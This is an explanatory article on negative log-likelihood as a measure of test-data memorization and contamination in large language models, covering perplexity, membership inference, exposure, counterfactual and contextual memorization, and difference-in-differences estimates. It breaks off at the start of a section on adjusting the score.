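# Negative log-likelihood as a proxy for memorization of test data in large language models, and its limits

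## What is negative log-likelihood, and what counts as memorizing test data?

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The lower the probability the model assigns to the text, the higher the NLL. Large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, learn by adjusting their internal numbers to lower the NLL of an enormous body of text, their training data. A text in the training data therefore tends to end up with a lower NLL than it would otherwise have had. For this reason, researchers often take an unusually low NLL on a question from a published test as a sign that the question was in the training data and that the model memorized it. If they are right, the model's score on the test may overstate its ability. But a text can also be easy to predict for reasons unrelated to training on it, so a low NLL does not by itself show that the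 model memorized the text.

### From tokens to a single number

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. In an example from *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018), a model that has just processed "Mary had a little" should give "lamb" a high probability and "the" a low one. Although "the" is a much more common word, the phrase calls for a noun.

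A chatbot writes by picking a token according to these probabilities, adding it to the text and repeating the process. Scoring a text that already exists requires no writing at all. The evaluator feeds in the whole text, the model computes its next-token probabilities at every position in a single pass, and the evaluator looks up the probability of the token that actually comes next. The name for this is teacher forcing. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, used it to compute how likely a model was to output a given passage of a book without ever asking the model to output it. The probability of the whole text is the product of the separate probabilities:

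$$p(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

Such products shrink quickly. Fifty tokens with a probability of 90% each give a product of about 0.5%, and a hundred such tokens give about 0.003%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign makes the sum positive:

$$\text{summed NLL}=-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i\mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$

With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and with base-2 logarithms it is the bit (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Long texts have larger sums than short ones simply because they have more tokens, so most work divides by length:

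$$\text{average NLL per token}=\frac{\text{summed NLL}}{n},\qquad \text{average NLL per character}=\frac{\text{summed NLL}}{\text{number of characters}}$$

Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token:

$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(\frac{\text{summed NLL in nats}}{n}\right)$$

A model that spread its probability evenly over ten tokens at every step would have a perplexity of 10. Perplexity is the exponential of the average NLL per token, so it ranks texts in the same order and carries no extra information. Papers use these terms inconsistently. Carlini and colleagues, for example, use "log-perplexity" to mean the summed NLL in bits, without dividing by length.

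Suppose a text begins "She wrote a history" and continues "of the Crimean War." The probabilities below are invented.

| Token | Probability | NLL in nats |
|---|---|---|
| of | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| the | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Crimean | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| War | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| . | 0.95 | 0.05 |

The summed NLL is about 4.98 nats, the average per token about 1.00, and the perplexity about 2.71. One token, "Crimean", supplies 78% of the sum. If the model had given that word a probability of 0.5, with the other four tokens unchanged, the sum would have fallen to about 1.77 and the perplexity to 1.42. Real text is commonly this lopsided because most tokens are easy to predict from the preceding ones, but a few names, numbers and unexpected words are not. This is also why several of the adjusted scores that researchers use instead of the plain average, such as Min-K%, include only the least probable tokens.

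The same example shows why the unit matters. Another model might split "Crimean" into two tokens, "Crime" and "an", with probabilities of 0.02 and almost 1. The summed NLL would still be 4.98, but the average over six tokens would drop to 0.83 and the perplexity to 2.30, although the second model predicts the text no better. The average over the text's 19 characters would remain 0.26 nats. Hugging Face's guide *Perplexity of fixed-length models* warns that how text is split into tokens directly affects perplexity and that comparisons between models have to allow for it.

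A token's score also depends on how much text the model sees before it. A model can take in only so many tokens at once, and if an evaluator cuts a long document into separate chunks, the model scores the first tokens of each chunk without the words that came before them. Hugging Face scored a standard collection of Wikipedia text with GPT-2 Large, an early OpenAI model with a limit of 1,024 tokens. Separate chunks gave a perplexity of 19.44. Overlapping the chunks by half, so that more tokens had a long run of text before them, gave 16.44. The model and the text were the same in both runs, and the difference is larger than some effects that people attribute to memorization. The first token of a text has nothing before it, so some software leaves it unscored and some predicts it from a special start marker.

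Strongly memorized text has a low average NLL. Cooper and colleagues, for example, counted a 50-token passage as extractable when the model's probability of producing it was at least 0.1%. This requires the tokens to have a geometric mean probability of at least about 87%, which is an average NLL of at most about 0.14 nats per token and a perplexity of at most about 1.15. Their probabilities differ slightly from those above because they assumed a common way of generating text in which the model chooses only among the 40 most probable tokens at each step. Any token outside the 40 has a probability of zero, which makes the NLL infinite. The formulas above use the whole vocabulary, so an improbable token raises the sum a lot but never makes it infinite.

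### Four claims about a test item

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with known answers that developers use to compare models. GSM8K, for example, consists of school-level math word problems. The headline result is usually the share of items the model gets right. It is meant to estimate how the model would do on other problems of the same kind, so the items have to be new to the model. Machine-learning researchers have long divided data into a training set, a validation set for checking progress during training, and a test set used once, at the end.

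Language models made it hard to keep test data separate from training data. Developers train the models on web text, and benchmark authors publish their items on the web or take them from it. The survey *Unveiling the Spectrum of Data Contamination in Language Models* (Deng, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) defines contamination as the inadvertent inclusion of benchmark or test data in training. Developers try to filter these items out but miss some.

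A hypothetical test includes a word problem about a baker, with the answer 42, and a teacher has copied the problem onto a public web page. People who say that a model "has seen the test" may mean any of four things about this problem, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for another.

One possibility is that the page was in the training data. This is called contamination, and it can occur even if the model learned nothing from the page. A text in the training data is called a member, and a text outside it is a non-member. Classifying a test item requires a convention for what counts as a match, because the teacher may have changed the baker's name or left out the answer. *Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (Singh, Kocyigit and colleagues, 2024) lists several conventions, which can give different results for the same item. The developers of GPT-3 counted an item as contaminated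 if a single run of 8 to 13 tokens, depending on the benchmark, also occurred in the training data. OpenAI later checked three random 50-character strings per item, and Google's team for the PaLM model required more than 70% of an item's short token runs to match.

Memorization means that training on the baker problem changed how well the model predicts it, compared with the text's baseline predictability, which is how well the same model would have predicted it without that training. Carlini and colleagues built a case in which the baseline is easy to reason about. They added the sentence "The random number is 281265017" to a small collection of financial news and trained a small model on it. The sentence had a summed NLL of 14.63 bits, while the lowest NLL for the same sentence with any other number was 18.56 bits. Since the digits were random, general knowledge of English or finance could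 not have made them easier to predict. The baseline is rarely this easy to reason about for benchmark items. The same researchers point out that any decent model of English should give "Mary had a little lamb" a lower NLL than "correct horse battery staple", even if only the second phrase was in its training data.

Memorization can also mean that the model can reproduce the item word for word, which researchers call extraction. A model can memorize a text in the sense above and still be very unlikely to output it. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, tested this with *The Da Vinci Code* and Llama 3.1 70B, a Meta model whose training data included the novel. They gave the model 50 tokens at a time and computed the probability of the next 50. For 68.5% of the book, that probability was higher than for any passage of a newer book by the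 same author that the model could not have trained on, excluding the newer book's quotations from older texts. But only 12.3% of the novel would be likely to appear verbatim within 100,000 attempts. Some of the memorized passages would take around 10²¹ attempts to produce.

A model can also reproduce text verbatim without having memorized it, particularly when the text is short. In a separate experiment on Wikipedia, the same researchers asked the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to continue passages by 10 tokens. It reproduced the true continuation for 7.5% of passages in its training data. The comparable rate was 1.8% for passages written after the data was collected, which the model could not have memorized, because ten tokens of an encyclopedia are sometimes predictable. With 50-token continuations, the rate for the newer passages fell almost to zero.

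The fourth claim is that contamination raised the model's score. Singh and colleagues estimate the gain by comparing the score on the whole benchmark with the score on the items that look clean. If a model gets 70% of all items right and 66% of the clean ones, the estimated gain is four points. This estimate depends on how accurately the items were sorted, and it doesn't show that contamination caused the difference, because the clean items may also be harder. A model can memorize items and gain little from them. Deng and colleagues describe an experiment by Magar and Schwartz, who mixed labelled test data into the training text of a BERT model (an older type of language model) and found that the model did not consistently use what it had memorized. Verbatim recall isn't necessary for a gain either, because on a multiple-choice test a faint association between a question and the correct letter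 is enough.

NLL bears most directly on whether a model has memorized a text, but even judging that requires an estimate of the baseline. If a model has memorized a text, it is fairly safe to infer that the text or a close copy was in its training data. However, a text in the training data was not necessarily memorized, and if its NLL is ordinary, it may have left no measurable trace. Showing that memorization inflated a test score requires separate evidence about the model's answers.

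### Question, answer, or both

An evaluator has to decide which tokens of a benchmark item to count. They can score the question alone, the answer given the question, or the two together. These are different measurements, so a reported "NLL of the item" is hard to interpret unless the evaluator specifies which one was used. Software makes it easy to supply some tokens only as context and leave them out of the sum; Hugging Face's example code does this by masking them.

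Averaging NLL over the question and answer together tends to hide how well the model predicts the answer. Suppose the baker problem has 60 tokens with an average NLL of 2.0 nats, and the answer is a single token. If the model assigns the answer a low probability, with an NLL of 3.0, the average over all 61 tokens is 2.02. If it assigns the answer a high probability, with an NLL of 0.1, the average is 1.97. The answer's NLL differs by 2.9 nats between the two cases, but the average differs by only about 0.05.

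Scoring the answer alone restores the difference but adds an ambiguity, because a model that can do the arithmetic will also give "42" a high probability. A model that succeeds on the benchmark will have a low NLL on the answer whether it relies on skill or memory. The NLL of the question is less ambiguous. A model can't use general ability to work out that the baker is called Marta and sells 14 loaves, so an unexpectedly low NLL on those details is better evidence that the text was in the training data. It doesn't show that the answer was there too, since websites often print questions without solutions. For multiple-choice benchmarks, an evaluator must also decide which options to include, if any. When Singh and colleagues searched training data for copies of such items, they joined the correct option to the question and left out the wrong ones. An evaluator computing NLL could do the same,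 or could include all the options in their published order, which is more distinctive text.

### Telling members from non-members

Membership inference is deciding from a model's behaviour whether a text was in its training data. To test how well a score does this, researchers need texts already known to be in the training data (members) or not in it (non-members). Suppose three members have average NLLs per token of 1.2, 1.9 and 2.4, and four non-members have 1.6, 2.2, 2.8 and 3.0. The members tend to have lower values, but the groups overlap.

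AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) summarizes the overlap. It is the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a more member-like score, here a lower NLL, than a randomly chosen non-member. Three members and four non-members make 12 pairs. The member with an NLL of 1.2 is below all four non-members, the one at 1.9 is below three, and the one at 2.4 is below two. The member therefore has the lower NLL in 9 of the 12 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.75. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

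To make an accusation about a particular item, the evaluator also needs a cut-off. If the evaluator flags every text with an average NLL below 2.0, the test catches two of the three members and wrongly flags one of the four non-members. The share of non-members wrongly flagged, here 25%, is the test's false-positive rate. Lowering the cut-off to 1.5 eliminates the false positive, but the test then catches only one member. AUROC averages over all possible cut-offs, so a test can have a respectable AUROC even if no cut-off catches many members at a low false-positive rate.

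The rarer contamination is, the lower the false-positive rate has to be. Suppose 50 of a benchmark's 1,000 items were in the training data. A test that catches 60% of members with a false-positive rate of 10% will flag 30 members and 95 non-members, so about three in four flagged items will be false positives. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it would flag the same 30 members but only nine or ten non-members, which is a usable result. Memorization researchers would generally rather miss some cases than overclaim, as Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues note, so they look mainly at performance at low false-positive rates. Showing that a rate is low takes many known non-members. A cut-off that flags none of four could still have a true false-positive rate well above 10%.

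### Who can compute the value

Calculating negative log-likelihood requires the model's probability for each token of a text that the evaluator supplies. Anyone with suitable hardware can get these probabilities from an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. vLLM, an open-source program for running such models, returns log probabilities for the supplied text through its prompt_logprobs setting. A separate setting, logprobs, covers only the tokens that the model generates. NVIDIA's *Additional Outputs* describes an option equivalent to prompt_logprobs in the company's own software.

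Commercial interfaces to closed models mostly withhold log probabilities. OpenAI's *Changelog* for 3 September 2026 lists them among the features that GPT-6 Astra does not support, and a thread on the company's developer forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes an error message that rules them out for reasoning models. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which covers using Claude models through software written for OpenAI's interface, lists the request for log probabilities as "ignored" and the matching field in the response as always empty. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, a thread on Google's developer forum, J_Kvt reported that Gemini 2.5 Flash returned log probabilities but the newer models did not. The reply was that this is the intended behaviour for the Gemini 3 series.

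Even commercial interfaces that return log probabilities may not return the ones needed to score a given text. Google's *Unlock Gemini’s reasoning* describes a Gemini feature that returned log probabilities for the tokens in the model's own output, plus up to 20 alternatives at each step. An outsider could try to submit a benchmark item one token at a time and look for the true next token among the alternatives. But improbable tokens are the most likely to be missing from a list of 20, and they contribute most of the negative log-likelihood. OpenAI's *Deprecations* gave a shutdown date of 28 September 2026 for the company's last models built simply to continue a text, including davinci-002, and by November OpenAI no longer listed them among the models awaiting shutdown.

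The restriction particularly affects this family of methods. Deng and colleagues tabulated 20 ways of detecting contamination, seven of which need token probabilities. The main advantage of those seven is that they don't need the training data, which developers publish even more rarely than weights. For most closed models, outsiders now have neither token probabilities nor training data. The developers have both and could run any of these tests. The OLMo models are among the few for which the public also has both, so researchers can check the result of an NLL test by looking up whether the text was in the training data.

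## What effect of training is the value meant to stand for?

### How a training step lowers a text's NLL

Pretraining, the first and longest stage of building a language model, lowers NLL directly. The training software takes a batch of texts, computes the model's NLL on them, and nudges every parameter (the internal numbers that determine the predictions) in the direction that reduces the batch's average. Then it moves on to the next batch. The directions come from the gradient, a list with one entry per parameter that gives the rate at which the NLL would rise if that parameter increased. Write ℓ(x; θ) for the NLL of text x under parameters θ, and η for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A step on x alone is

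$$\theta_{\text{new}}=\theta_{\text{old}}-\eta\,\nabla \ell(x;\theta_{\text{old}})$$

For a small step, the change in NLL is roughly the gradient multiplied by the change in the parameters:

$$\ell(x;\theta_{\text{new}})\approx \ell(x;\theta_{\text{old}})-\eta\,\lVert\nabla \ell(x;\theta_{\text{old}})\rVert^2$$

A small enough gradient descent step on a text lowers that text's NLL unless the gradient is zero, because the decrease is approximately proportional to the gradient's squared length.

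Real batches contain many texts. If there are m of them, the change in the NLL of x is approximately

$$-\frac{\eta}{m}\Big(\lVert\nabla \ell(x)\rVert^2+\sum_{x_j\neq x}\nabla \ell(x)\cdot\nabla \ell(x_j)\Big)$$

The squared term is the contribution of x itself. The sum is the contribution of the other texts in the batch, which also lowers the NLL of x if they move the parameters in a similar direction to x. Texts on the same subject or in the same format tend to do this. If the developers had left x out, the model would have lost the squared term but kept the reduction from similar texts, so that reduction is part of the baseline. Modern training software rescales the gradient before applying it, so these formulas indicate the direction of the effect better than its size.

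Training can lower a text's NLL more when the model predicts the text badly to begin with. Before computing probabilities, the model gives each possible next token a score. Raising the true token's score lowers its NLL at a rate of 1 − p, where p is the token's current probability. That rate is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 2% and 0.05 for one with a probability of 95%. A text made up of tokens the model already predicts well therefore contributes little to the parameter updates.

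Carlini and colleagues observed the effect of single batches on their small model of financial news. They kept the training data in a fixed order, so that their inserted random number came up at the same point in every pass, and tested the model after each batch. The number became much more predictable, relative to other numbers, right after the batch that contained it. This relative predictability then declined over the batches that did not contain it. A final model's NLL on a text reflects both the initial effect of training on that text and the effect of later training.

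Privacy researchers were using this effect to detect training data before today's chatbots existed. Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, analysed membership inference by an attacker who sees the model's loss on a record. Loss is the general name for the quantity that training minimizes, which for a language model is NLL. Suppose the loss can never exceed some ceiling, and the attacker answers "non-member" with a probability equal to the loss divided by the ceiling. The attacker's advantage is the share of members correctly identified minus the false-positive rate, and Yeom and colleagues proved that

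$$\text{advantage}=\frac{\text{average loss on new records}-\text{average loss on training records}}{\text{ceiling}}$$

With a ceiling of 10 nats and average losses of 2.3 and 2.0 nats, the advantage over guessing is 0.03, or three percentage points. *Revisiting Membership Inference Under Realistic Assumptions* (2020) describes the more familiar version of the attack, which labels every record with a loss below a fixed threshold as a member. On one of the paper's datasets, no threshold brought the false-positive rate below 10%.

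The theorem assumes that members and new records come from the same source, in which case a gap between their average losses must be due to training. It does not guarantee this for a single record, whose loss may be low for the same reason that many new records have a low loss.

### One observation, two unknowns

Counterfactual memorization puts a number on the effect of training on an item. It is the item's log-likelihood under the model that trained on it, minus its log-likelihood under the model that the same training would have produced without it. Since NLL is log-likelihood with the sign reversed,

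$$\text{memorization}(x)=\log p_{\text{with}}(x)-\log p_{\text{without}}(x)=\text{NLL}_{\text{without}}(x)-\text{NLL}_{\text{with}}(x)$$

The NLL without the item is the baseline, so

$$\text{observed NLL}=\text{baseline NLL}-\text{memorization}$$

An evaluator who scores a benchmark item observes only its negative log-likelihood, which equals the baseline minus the memorization effect. That single value can't determine both unknowns. An average of 1.0 nats per token could result from a baseline of 2.5 and a memorization effect of 1.5, or from a baseline of 1.0 and no memorization.

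In this invented example, two texts are both in the training data. One is a stock phrase, such as the standard wording of a copyright notice. The other is an odd version of the baker problem in which Marta pays her rent in loaves. The values are averages per token, in nats.

| Text | NLL had the model not trained on it | NLL after training on it | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 |
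| Odd word problem | 2.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |

The model memorized only the problem, but no cut-off on raw NLL flags the problem without also flagging the phrase. A cut-off of 0.5 flags only the phrase, and a cut-off of 1.2 flags both. If the problem has 60 tokens, its summed NLL has fallen by 90 nats, so its probability has grown by a factor of about 10³⁹. Even so, the model would produce the full text from scratch with a probability of only about 10⁻²⁶.

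The same reversal occurs in experiments. In *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025) trained models on artificial languages with grammars they had specified, so they knew how predictable each language was. They checked for memorization at the point in training when the model predicted new strings best. With a fixed cut-off of 0.2, almost all training strings in a highly predictable language counted as memorized, and none did in a highly varied language. When they instead compared each string's loss with an estimate of what it would have been without training on that string, nearly all the strings in the varied language counted as memorized, but only some in the predictable one did.

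For natural text, *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh, 2026) gives the example of a model that continues "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", either because it memorized that sentence or because "John Doe" is a common placeholder name. The paper separates the two explanations by comparing the probability of a continuation after its true opening with its average probability after other openings from the training data. By this test, 55% to 90% of the sequences that the usual criterion labels as memorized by the largest Llama and OPT models were merely common.

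To validate the ratio, Tiwari and colleagues chose 50 passages from Wikipedia text and retrained a small model without each one in turn. The ratio had a correlation of 0.71 with counterfactual memorization, which is fairly strong but still allows large errors on individual passages. The ratio should also misjudge text that a model can work out from the opening. For example, the numbers from 26 to 50 are very likely after the numbers from 1 to 25 and very unlikely after most other openings, so the ratio is high, but a model that can count can continue the sequence without having memorized it.

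### Random strings as a built-in baseline

As early as 2018, Carlini and colleagues wrote that summed NLL is "ill suited as a direct measure of memorization" because its value depends heavily on the model, the application and the dataset. They instead inserted a random string into the training data and ranked its NLL against those of the strings they could have inserted but did not.

With the format "The random number is" followed by nine digits, there are a billion possible strings. The researchers draw one at random, add it to the training data, train the model and sort all billion strings by NLL. The inserted string's rank is its position in that list, starting from the lowest NLL. Its exposure is

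$$\text{exposure}=\log_2(\text{number of possible strings})-\log_2(\text{rank})$$

If the inserted string ranks first, its exposure is log₂ of a billion, or about 30. At rank 1,000 it would be about 20, and in the middle of the list it would be 1. A string the model never trained on would have about a one in a thousand chance of reaching an exposure of 10 or more, because it would have to land in the top 1/1,024 of the list by luck. Exposure therefore comes with a false-positive rate, unlike a raw NLL. Scoring a billion strings takes a lot of compute, so Carlini and colleagues usually scored a sample and fitted a smooth curve to the results.

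Choosing the inserted number at random makes up for the missing baseline. Some numbers are easier to predict than others even for a model that never trained on any of them, but an easy number is no more likely to be inserted than a hard one. The inserted number 281265017 ranked first in its list even though 0 was the model's most likely first digit. The numbers ranked just below it were almost all copies of it with a digit or two changed. Training on one number had evidently made similar numbers more predictable too, so the gap between the inserted number and the next one understates the effect.

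Exposure varied widely between systems. In a translation model trained on 100,000 sentence pairs, inserting a string once made it about a thousand times more likely than chance. In Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing email sentences, which trained on about a billion word sequences, a string reached an exposure of 10 only after 10,000 insertions.

Exposure answers the question for strings that someone planted before training. It can't be computed in the same way for a benchmark item already in circulation, because the item's author didn't draw the wording from a list of equally plausible alternatives. For example, "Marta sells 14 loaves" may be easier to predict than "Marta sells 83 loaves" for any model trained on text about bakeries. Ordinary items therefore need a different baseline.

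### Retraining without the item

The most direct way to find the baseline is to train the model again without the item. *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why* (Feldman and Zhang, 2020) applies this idea to image classifiers. It defines memorization of a picture's label as the model's chance of getting the label right when the picture is in the training data, minus its chance when the picture is left out. Training is partly random, so estimating each chance requires averaging over many runs. Leaving out one picture at a time to estimate the effect to within about 0.1 for every picture in a set of 50,000 would take millions of training runs.

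They avoided this by training each model on a random 70% of the pictures. Each model is then a "with" model for the pictures it was trained on and a "without" model for the rest, so the same runs give estimates for the whole dataset. This reduced the number of runs to 2,000 for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 4,000 for each of two smaller collections. About 32% of ImageNet's training pictures had a memorization score of at least 0.3.

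Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, applied the method to text. For each of three datasets, they trained 400 models with about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of some two million documents, so a typical document was in the training data of about 100 models and missing from about 300. They measured the share of tokens for which the model's top prediction was correct, not NLL, so their scores are differences in accuracy and can't be converted into nats.

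The highest scores went to unusual text, such as articles in capital letters, tables and passages in several languages. One all-capitals news item scored 0.65, so models that had trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens correctly than models that had not. Reports of particular events tended to score in the middle. Automatically generated articles about stock options, which differ mainly in the company's name and the prices, scored near the bottom, two of them at about 0.036. As with the stock phrase in the invented example, a model that trained on hundreds of such articles can predict another without having seen it. The most difficult texts also scored low, because even the models that trained on them failed to learn them.

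Leaving out one copy of a text changes little if the model still trains on the others. Among about 38,000 news articles with at least one near-duplicate in the dataset, those with more near-duplicates tended to have lower memorization scores (correlation −0.39). This is sensible if the score is meant to measure how much one document matters, but it is badly misleading for a test item that appears on a hundred web pages. The score for each page could be near zero even if the model had memorized the item. The relevant comparison for contamination is with a model that trained on no copy of the item.

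In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) trained pairs of models that allow this comparison. The models had 1 billion or 8 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens. One model in each pair trained on ordinary web text, and the other on the same text with extra passages inserted, including items from several well-known benchmarks. The researchers randomly assigned each passage to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. Before training, they deleted 7,540 documents that matched the passages from the web text, so the model without insertions should have seen hardly any copies. The passages assigned to appear 0 times also provide a baseline within the model trained with insertions.

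Few developers could practically do this for their own systems. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022) rejected counterfactual definitions as impractical for large models because they can require hundreds or thousands of training runs. Compute was still a constraint in *What do Reward Models Memorize?* (2026), a study of models that score chatbot answers according to human preferences, which could hold out each example only five times. Training one model with the item and one without takes much less compute. *TRAP* (2026) points out that such a pair gives an unbiased estimate if both models train in the same way and a coin toss decides which of them gets the item. But the estimate is noisy, because two training runs would differ somewhat even on identical data. Zhang and colleagues found that a single pair was too noisy to be useful.

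### Using the model's own history

*Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (Lesci, Meister and colleagues, 2024) raises a further objection to retraining. Averaging over hundreds of models shows what a training procedure tends to do with a text, but an evaluator usually wants to know what happened in one particular model. The paper proposes a method that requires no retraining and instead uses checkpoints (copies of the model saved at different points in training) and a record of when each text was used.

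A simple approach would be to take the final model and compare its average NLL on a batch of training texts with its average on a validation set, texts that the developers kept out of training. This works if the two groups are equally easy to begin with. They may not be, for instance if the developers removed duplicates from the training data but not from the validation set. The solution, a standard one in economics called difference-in-differences, is to compare changes. With Ȳ for the average log-likelihood of a group of texts, g for the step at which the model trained on the batch and c for a later checkpoint, the estimate is

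$$\big(\bar Y_c(\text{batch})-\bar Y_{g-1}(\text{batch})\big)-\big(\bar Y_c(\text{validation})-\bar Y_{g-1}(\text{validation})\big)$$

Suppose the batch's average NLL falls from 2.60 nats per token just before the model trains on it to 2.35 at the later checkpoint. Meanwhile, the validation set's average falls from 2.70 to 2.55 because the model is getting better at language in general. The batch's NLL fell by 0.25 and the validation set's by 0.15, so the estimated memorization is 0.10 nats per token. Comparing only the final values would have given a gap of 0.20, half of which existed before the model had seen the batch.

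The estimate rests on two assumptions. The "parallel trends" assumption is that, if the model had not trained on the batch, the batch's average would have changed as much as the validation set's did. This could fail if the validation set contained a different kind of text, on which the model improved at a different pace. The "no anticipation" assumption is that training on a batch has no effect before it happens. Lesci and colleagues also used a version of the training data with duplicates removed, so that other copies of a text would be less likely to distort the results.

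They applied the method to Pythia, eight open models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, trained on the same data in the same order. They scored 14,300 training sequences and 2,000 validation sequences, each about 2,000 tokens long, at 96 checkpoints from the first pass through the data. They treated all the batches between two consecutive checkpoints as one group, because the checkpoints were 1,000 training steps apart, and sampled 100 sequences from each group.

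Every group showed some memorization at the first checkpoint after the model trained on it. This immediate effect rose and fell with the learning rate, as the gradient formula would suggest, and was stronger earlier in training. But by the end of the first pass, many groups' estimates were no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, and the groups the model saw last were the most memorized. Lesci and colleagues suspect that the learning rate explains this too, since large steps overwrite more of what the model learned earlier than the small steps near the end do. Memorization was stronger and lasted longer in larger models, and in the smallest it did not persist at all. In general, what remained levelled off after about 25,000 steps. The pattern across training was similar enough between sizes that results from a model with 410 million parameters could predict the pattern in the one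 with 12 billion.

The method can't determine whether a model memorized the baker problem. For a single item, the estimate would be the model's improvement on that item minus its average improvement on the validation set. However, models improve on different texts at different rates for reasons unrelated to training on them. An arithmetic problem may become much easier when the model learns to multiply, and this would look like memorization. Over a large group of texts, such differences tend to cancel out, and the parallel-trends assumption only requires the averages to match. But the average estimate for a group can be close to zero even if the model memorized a handful of its texts very well.

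Influence functions are meant to give estimates for single items without retraining. They use calculus to approximate how the parameters would change if an item were removed. The approximation assumes that training has fully converged and that the loss has a simple bowl shape around the final parameters. Lesci and colleagues note that language models typically satisfy neither condition, so the estimates can be badly biased. Most evaluators therefore look for a substitute baseline, such as the item's NLL under a reference model.

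### Other definitions and the baselines they assume

Researchers use "memorization" for several other quantities, each with its own assumption about how the model would have handled the text without training on it.

| Definition | A text counts as memorized if | Assumed baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual | the model predicts it better than it would have without training on it | the same training without the text |
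| Extraction | the model reproduces it word for word from its opening | the model would have failed without training on it |
| Compression by prompt | a prompt shorter than the text makes the model output it | other models would need a prompt at least as long |
| Compression by probability | its NLL is lower than under a reference model | the reference model captures the general patterns of the data |
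| Contextual | its NLL is lower than the model could reach at any stage without it | the best value from training without the text |

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* defines extraction strictly. A string is extractable with k tokens of context if it follows some k-token prefix in the training data and the model reproduces it exactly from that prefix when always picking the most probable next token. Lesci and colleagues observe that using this to measure memorization amounts to setting the baseline to zero. That is reasonable for a long, complicated string, but not for a short or simple one, such as some of the ten-token Wikipedia continuations described earlier.

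Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) tested the zero baseline in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. They collected 50-token sequences whose second half a model could complete from the first, deleted every exact copy from the training data, and trained a new model from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the sequences. Many of these had near-duplicates that the deletion missed, and others followed a pattern such as counting. When the researchers also deleted partial matches, the figure fell to about 1%. The zero baseline is therefore fairly accurate for sequences of this length, provided that near-copies are also removed.

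Extraction also misses weaker effects. In the 8-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, Wei and colleagues found a statistically significant difference in NLL for Wikipedia passages after 4 insertions, but found a difference in verbatim reproduction only after 16.

Compression definitions start from the idea that a model which has stored a text can be used to write it down more briefly. *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression* (Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues, 2024) divides the length of the text by the length of the shortest prompt that produces it, both in tokens, and generally counts the text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. The prompt "count from 1 to 1000" gives a very high ratio because it produces thousands of tokens, and the paper sets such cases aside as a grey area. It also suggests a threshold based on how well a model that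 never trained on the text can compress it, which would bring back the counterfactual baseline.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measure compression with NLL. A text's summed NLL in bits is about the number of bits that an ideal code based on the model's predictions needs to store it. They count how many bits the trained model saves compared with a reference model that represents general knowledge of the data, and count zero if it saves none. If the reference model gave the odd word problem its true baseline of 2.5 nats per token, the saving over 60 tokens would be 90 nats, or about 130 bits. The stock phrase would score zero. For random strings, where the exact baseline is known, they estimated that GPT-type models can store about 3.6 bits per parameter. For real text, their reference was a larger model whose training data included all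 of the smaller model's. To the extent that the larger model also memorized those texts, the method understates the smaller model's memorization.

Contextual memorization, which Ghosh and colleagues propose, sets a stricter baseline. When a model goes through the same data many times, its NLL on a text outside the data first falls as the model learns the language, then rises as it overfits. Counterfactual memorization compares the two models at the same point in training. Contextual memorization uses the lowest NLL that the text reached at any point without being trained on, so its score can never exceed the counterfactual one. If the odd word problem stood at 2.5 nats per token at the end of training without it but had been as low as 2.2 earlier, its contextual memorization would be 1.2 nats instead of 1.5. Ghosh and colleagues report the difference as a fraction of the baseline, which makes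 it 0.55 instead of 0.60.

The choice of definition can reverse the order in which texts appear to be memorized. Ghosh and colleagues followed three strings of different frequency through the same training run. With a fixed cut-off, the most frequent string counted as memorized first, after 6 passes through the data, and the others after 10 and 12. Both the counterfactual and the contextual measure put the rarest string first, because a common string shares more of its structure with the rest of the data, so its NLL has to fall below a lower baseline. The difference between those two measures probably matters less for large language models, which mostly train on each text once or a few times. Their NLL on new text tends to keep falling until late in training, so the best baseline and the final one should be close.

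## How is the value adjusted before it is used as a memorization score?

Evaluators rarely know an item's baseline predictability, so they estimate it and adjust the NLL accordingly. Mattern, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2023), in *Membership Inference Attacks against Language Models via Neighbourhood Comparison*, gave a general form for such adjustments:

$$\text{score}(x)=\text{NLL}(x)-d(x)$$

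Here d(x) estimates the baseline. If the estimate were exact, the score would be the memorization effect with its sign reversed, so a lower score more strongly suggests that x was in the training data. Some adjustments divide by an estimate instead of subtracting one. Others use no separate estimate and assume that certain parts of any unseen text are about equally hard to predict.

### Length and compressibility

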